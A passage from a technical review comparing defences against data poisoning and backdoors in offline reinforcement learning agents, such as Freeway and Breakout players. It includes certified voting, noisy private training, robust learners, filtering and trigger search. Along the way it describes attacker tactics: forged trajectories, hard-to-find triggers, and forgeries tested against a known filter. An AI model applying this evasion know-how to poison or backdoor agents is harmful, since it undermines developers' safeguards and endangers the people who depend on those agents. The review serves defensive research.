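The developer has to estimate these probabilities from the 50 policies. Even if all of them choose up, the developer can only conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that a new policy would choose up at least 85% of the time and any other action at most 15%. With ε at 0.1, the threshold is then 8, and it would be 20 with 500 unanimous policies.

The proof covers the action that a new policy is most likely to choose, but a vote of 50 policies only estimates which action that is. If poisoning within the threshold leaves two actions almost equally likely, the vote can still pick the wrong one by chance.

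For the return, the proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity is the area under its tail probabilities. If b is the highest possible return, J is the integral of Pr[return > t] from t = 0 to b. Privacy limits how far each of those probabilities can fall, so it also limits how far the area can shrink:

J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(π) − bδ)

Here ε and δ are the totals for all r records. If δ is negligible, the agent keeps at least half its return as long as the total ε is at most ln 2, about 0.69. If each trajectory contributed 0.01 to ε, the guarantee would cover 69 trajectories. The calculation doesn't follow branches, so it works for full-length games, random environments and continuous actions, none of which COPA-Search can handle.

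The developer must also estimate J(π), the return without an attack, by letting the policies play. The paper uses 500 plays, ten by each policy, and a standard inequality that allows for an error of 8.7% of b. The paper's formula adds this margin when it should subtract it, which is presumably a misprint. More seriously, ten plays by the same policy are not independent samples of the training process, and counting only the 50 policies as independent would raise the margin to 28% of b.

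The bound on the return also applies to one noisy policy acting alone. An agent that combines all 50 policies depends on the data through each of them, so its total ε could be up to 50 times as large.

### What the noise achieved

The experiments used 2 million transitions for each game, or 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. The table gives the results for DQN and includes, for comparison, a COPA agent that uses the per-state vote with 50 sub-policies.

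| | Return without an attack | Average threshold, trajectories | Average threshold, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway, noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 128.1 |
| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Freeway, noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | – |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout, noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
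| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Breakout, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | – |

In Freeway, noise level 2 gives about the same clean return as COPA and a threshold nearly six times as high. In Breakout, noise level 1.5 gives a clean return comparable to COPA's, but the threshold is only 15% higher. More noise raises the threshold further but lowers the return, sharply for some learners. With C51, noise level 2 cut the Breakout return from 389.3 to 102.7.

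These thresholds come from Rényi differential privacy, a variant that gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss over thousands of training steps. Under the definition given above, the Freeway threshold at noise level 1 drops from 32.6 trajectories to 0.3, and no trajectory threshold in Breakout exceeds 0.1.

The paper also tested the defence on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions. Noise level 2 lowered the clean return from 96.5 to 87.0. With 10% of the 2,000 trajectories poisoned, the guaranteed average return is 48.8, and with 20% it is 23.2. Reversing the sign of every reward in 20% of the trajectories left an average return of 61.0, and replacing those rewards with random numbers left 75.9. Neither attack was designed to exploit this defence, so the gap between 23.2 and 61.0 doesn't show how loose the bound is.

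### Seven per cent against 0.008%

The paper claims that its Freeway agent keeps at least half its return with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of this roughly 900-fold difference comes from the different sizes of the datasets.

The figure of 7.17% means 70 of 976 trajectories. COPA's 0.008% must refer to its original dataset of 121,892 trajectories, because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory. COPA's figure is therefore about 10 trajectories, compared with 70. In Breakout, the published 2.05% and 0.0075% are about 75 and 16 trajectories respectively.

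The percentage of poisoned data matters with noisy training, because a larger dataset makes any given trajectory less likely to turn up in a round. The threshold should therefore grow with the dataset, whereas the ceiling of 25 for a vote of 50 stays the same however much data there is. The experiments didn't vary the amount of data, so they don't show how fast the threshold would grow.

The 7% also applies only to an attacker who poisons whole trajectories. For scattered transitions, the paper reports that the return bound tolerates about ten times as many changes, which would be about 700 of 2 million, or 0.035%. For single actions, the highest average is 160 transitions, or 0.008%. An attacker who alters 1% of the steps throughout the dataset changes 20,000 transitions and affects nearly every trajectory, so neither version of the guarantee applies.

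The count also depends on whether an edit to an existing trajectory is one change or two. COPA counts a replacement as two, so its 10 covers five replacements. The privacy paper defines an alteration as a single change, so its 70 would cover 70 alterations. However, the usual privacy calculation for this kind of training takes one addition or removal as its unit. If the paper's figure comes from that calculation unchanged, an alteration should count as two changes, and the 70 covers 35 alterations.

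COPA's thresholds are certain, given its assumptions, while each privacy threshold has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which allows for an average of one wrong threshold in a 1,000-step episode. COPA-Search also bounds the return of every poisoned agent within the budget, whereas the privacy bound applies to an average over training runs and plays. An average of half the normal return could mean that every policy earns half as much, or that half of the policies earn no return. The privacy bound therefore doesn't guarantee the performance of the one policy that a developer trains and puts in a car.

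On the evidence so far, noise is the better defence for a game like Freeway if the attacker forges whole trajectories and an average is good enough. In Breakout, one extra trajectory hardly justifies giving up certainty.

### Learners built for corrupted data

Many researchers have tried to make a single learner less sensitive to bad data without computing a certificate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did early theoretical work on this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an attacker who tampers with data after it is collected. Their algorithm relies on robust supervised learning, which uses prediction methods that still work when some examples are bad.

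Results of this kind bound the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one, based on how much of the data is corrupt. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that these results usually assume a simplified task, such as a linear MDP, and that nobody can obtain the best possible policy in practice. A developer therefore can't derive a guarantee such as "this agent will still cross the road six times" from the bound. Theoretical work continues, for instance in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025), which contains proofs but no experiments.

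More practical methods change how the learner treats surprising data. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe several in their survey of the field. One uses the Huber loss, which penalizes large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. With a squared loss, an error of 1,000 influences the estimate a thousand times as much as an error of 1, but with a Huber loss whose limit is set at 1, the two have equal influence. This resembles the cap in step 3 of the noisy training, but without the noise it gives no provable guarantee about the finished policy. Another method treats a trajectory as a sequence and corrects doubtful actions and rewards as it learns.

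Experiments on such learners often corrupt far more data than any certificate covers. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) corrupts 30% of each dataset in its main experiments. Its method looks for parameters where small changes barely raise the training error. The simplest corruption adds random noise to a recorded state s:

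ŝ = s + λ × std(s)

Each component of λ is a random number between −ε and ε, and std(s) is the standard deviation of the corresponding component of the state. Here ε sets the size of the noise and is unrelated to privacy. If a car's position has a standard deviation of 10 metres and ε is 1, the noise changes the recorded position by up to 10 metres. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) also uses noise of this form, and keeps corrupting the data while the agent continues to learn online.

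The sharpness-aware paper also tests a deliberate attack, which trains an agent and then searches for the changes that do the most harm according to that agent's value estimates. Even this attack aims only to make the policy worse, so a learner that withstands 30% corruption of this kind may still fail against far fewer forgeries that all push it towards the same wrong action.

### Agents that keep learning as they act

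Some agents can adapt to a new task without changing their parameters after training. They use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to infer what to do next from a record of their recent actions and rewards. An attacker can mislead such an agent by falsifying the rewards in that record while the agent acts. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, train an agent to withstand this. The agent's original training data are clean, so the method doesn't defend against forged training trajectories.

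In the simplest experiment, the agent makes 500 choices among five slot machines. Each machine's average payout lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker can falsify the reward for 40% of the choices. If the attacker lowers those rewards by 2, a machine that pays 0.9 on average appears to pay 0.1.

The agent trains against 200 attackers, one per task. Each attacker learns to lower the agent's true reward and is penalised for exceeding its budget. Meanwhile, the agent learns to identify the best action from the falsified record.

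Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best machine. When each method faced attackers trained against it, the new agent's regret was 24.2, compared with 59.4 for the same kind of agent without its training. Thompson sampling, a standard method, had a regret of 94.3, and a method designed for corrupted rewards had 82.5. Without an attack, the new agent did slightly worse than before (13.0 against 11.5), and Thompson sampling did best at 8.7. The new agent also did worse than Thompson sampling when the falsification was random.

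Sasnauskas and colleagues undid most of this gain by training attackers that read the history and adapt to the agent's behaviour. The agent's regret rose to 88.1, about as high as for the standard methods. Training the agent against adaptive attackers lowered its regret under attack to 37.1 but raised its regret without an attack to 21.3. The defence therefore depends on which attackers the developer includes in training.

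On a small grid where the agent had to find the more valuable of two goals, the method also lowered the reward without an attack from 306.8 to 267.4, but raised the reward under attack from 143.5 to 242.2. The method needs somebody to supply the best action for each training task. When 30% of those actions were only second best, the regret on the slot machines under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest why the approach should generalize, but they don't prove a bound.

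### Filtering and repairing the data

An alternative to voting is to find the forged data and discard it. To test how much a perfect filter could help, Liu and colleagues added noise to recordings of three simulated robots, removed exactly the corrupted samples, and trained five learners on the rest. Performance did not fully recover, particularly when they started with only a tenth of the dataset. Removing single steps leaves gaps in the trajectories, and learners that treat a trajectory as a sequence failed on the incomplete ones.

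Their own method therefore repairs the data instead:

1. Add noise to every sample until clean and corrupted ones look much alike, and train a network to predict the noise.
2. Show this network each original step together with its neighbours. If it predicts a lot of noise at that step, mark the step as corrupt.
3. Train a second network on the steps that passed, and use it to clean up the others.

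Learners trained on the repaired data did almost as well as those trained on the clean originals. Most step-by-step learners did about as well with repaired data as with perfectly filtered data, and sequence learners did much better with repaired data.

The theory behind the detector assumes that corruption is bounded Gaussian noise. The signal it looks for is proportional to the square of the noise, so an attacker who halves the noise cuts the signal to a quarter. An attacker can also avoid noise altogether, for example by attaching false rewards to a genuine recording of somebody playing Freeway badly. A detector that examines only states would find no corruption in that recording, because the screens are unaltered.

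Zhao and colleagues' backdoor attack uses forged records designed to look normal. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can also test each forgery and submit only those that pass, so a filter that catches 90% of forgeries in an experiment might catch none of this attacker's.

Strict filters have a drawback even without an attacker. The steps that look most unusual may be the rare emergencies from which the agent has to learn to brake. Some attacks are designed to remove exactly this behaviour from the data, and a careless filter would have the same effect.

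Training one detector or repair network on all the trajectories also cancels a vote's certificate, for the same reason as sharing an encoder.

### Looking for a trigger

A developer who can't inspect the data, or has only bought a finished policy, can search the policy itself for a backdoor. This usually means looking for a small pattern that makes the policy take the same action on many different screens.

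A patch of 3 by 3 pixels fits in 32,864 places on a Freeway screen. With 128 possible colours, that makes about 4.2 million single-colour patches, and a developer could try them all on a few dozen screens. If each of the nine pixels can have its own colour, there are about 9 × 10^18 patterns for each place. The developer then has to use the network's gradients to guide the search, which may miss the right pattern.

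An attacker who expects this test can choose a trigger that isn't a patch, such as a faint tint over the whole screen or a particular arrangement of cars, so failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that there is none. The developer also can't rely on further clean training to remove a backdoor, because BAFFLE's backdoors survived it.

A successful search is more useful because the developer can paste the trigger into recorded screens and count the votes, which gives the thresholds that ordinary play can't reveal. Searching each sub-policy separately also helps. If a patch controls only sub-policy 17, the developer can look for forgeries in part 17 of the data.

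Noisy training offers some protection against undiscovered triggers. Its lower bound on the return holds for any fixed test of the finished policy, including play with a sticker on the screen. If the developer starts from trusted data and the sticker wouldn't affect a policy trained on that data, later poisoning within the budget can't push the average return with the sticker below the bound.

### Choosing a defence

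The methods can be combined, but a certificate still holds only if every step they share satisfies the certificate's assumptions. The table lists what each method provides on its own.

| Defence | Attacker it covers | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-state vote over split data | Adds or removes up to K trajectories, or controls K finished sub-policies | The action on a state does not change; a lower bound on the return in short, deterministic episodes | Many policies to train and run, each with less data; never withstands more than half of them |
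| Vote over recent steps | The same | The same, but only for a given sequence of states | Slow or unstable reactions; large losses of return in Breakout and Highway |
| Overlapping training sets, or a second round | Adds or removes up to K trajectories | Often a slightly higher threshold | Many times the training, or sub-policies that can rank every action |
| Vote among groups of participants | Malicious participants who send any update they like | The action does not change if few enough groups contain one | An honest server, verified identities and fewer participants per policy |
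| Noise in training | Changes up to r trajectories or r transitions | The most likely action and a minimum average return, with high confidence | 5–30% of the clean return with DQN, more with some learners; many noisy policies to train |
| Corruption-robust theory | Corrupts a limited amount of the data | A limit on the gap to the best possible policy | Simplifying assumptions about the task |
| Robust training of a single learner | Adds limited noise, random or chosen to do harm | None, only measured results | Little protection to count on against an attacker who wants a particular action |
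| Training against simulated attackers | Falsifies rewards while the agent acts | None, and adaptive attackers need separate training | Known best actions for training; 13% of the clean reward in the grid task |
| Filtering and repair | Leaves traces that the detector recognizes | None against an attacker who knows the detector | Possible loss of rare, genuine data; can cancel a vote's certificate |
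| Trigger search | Plants a backdoor with a simple trigger | None if the search finds nothing | Computing time |
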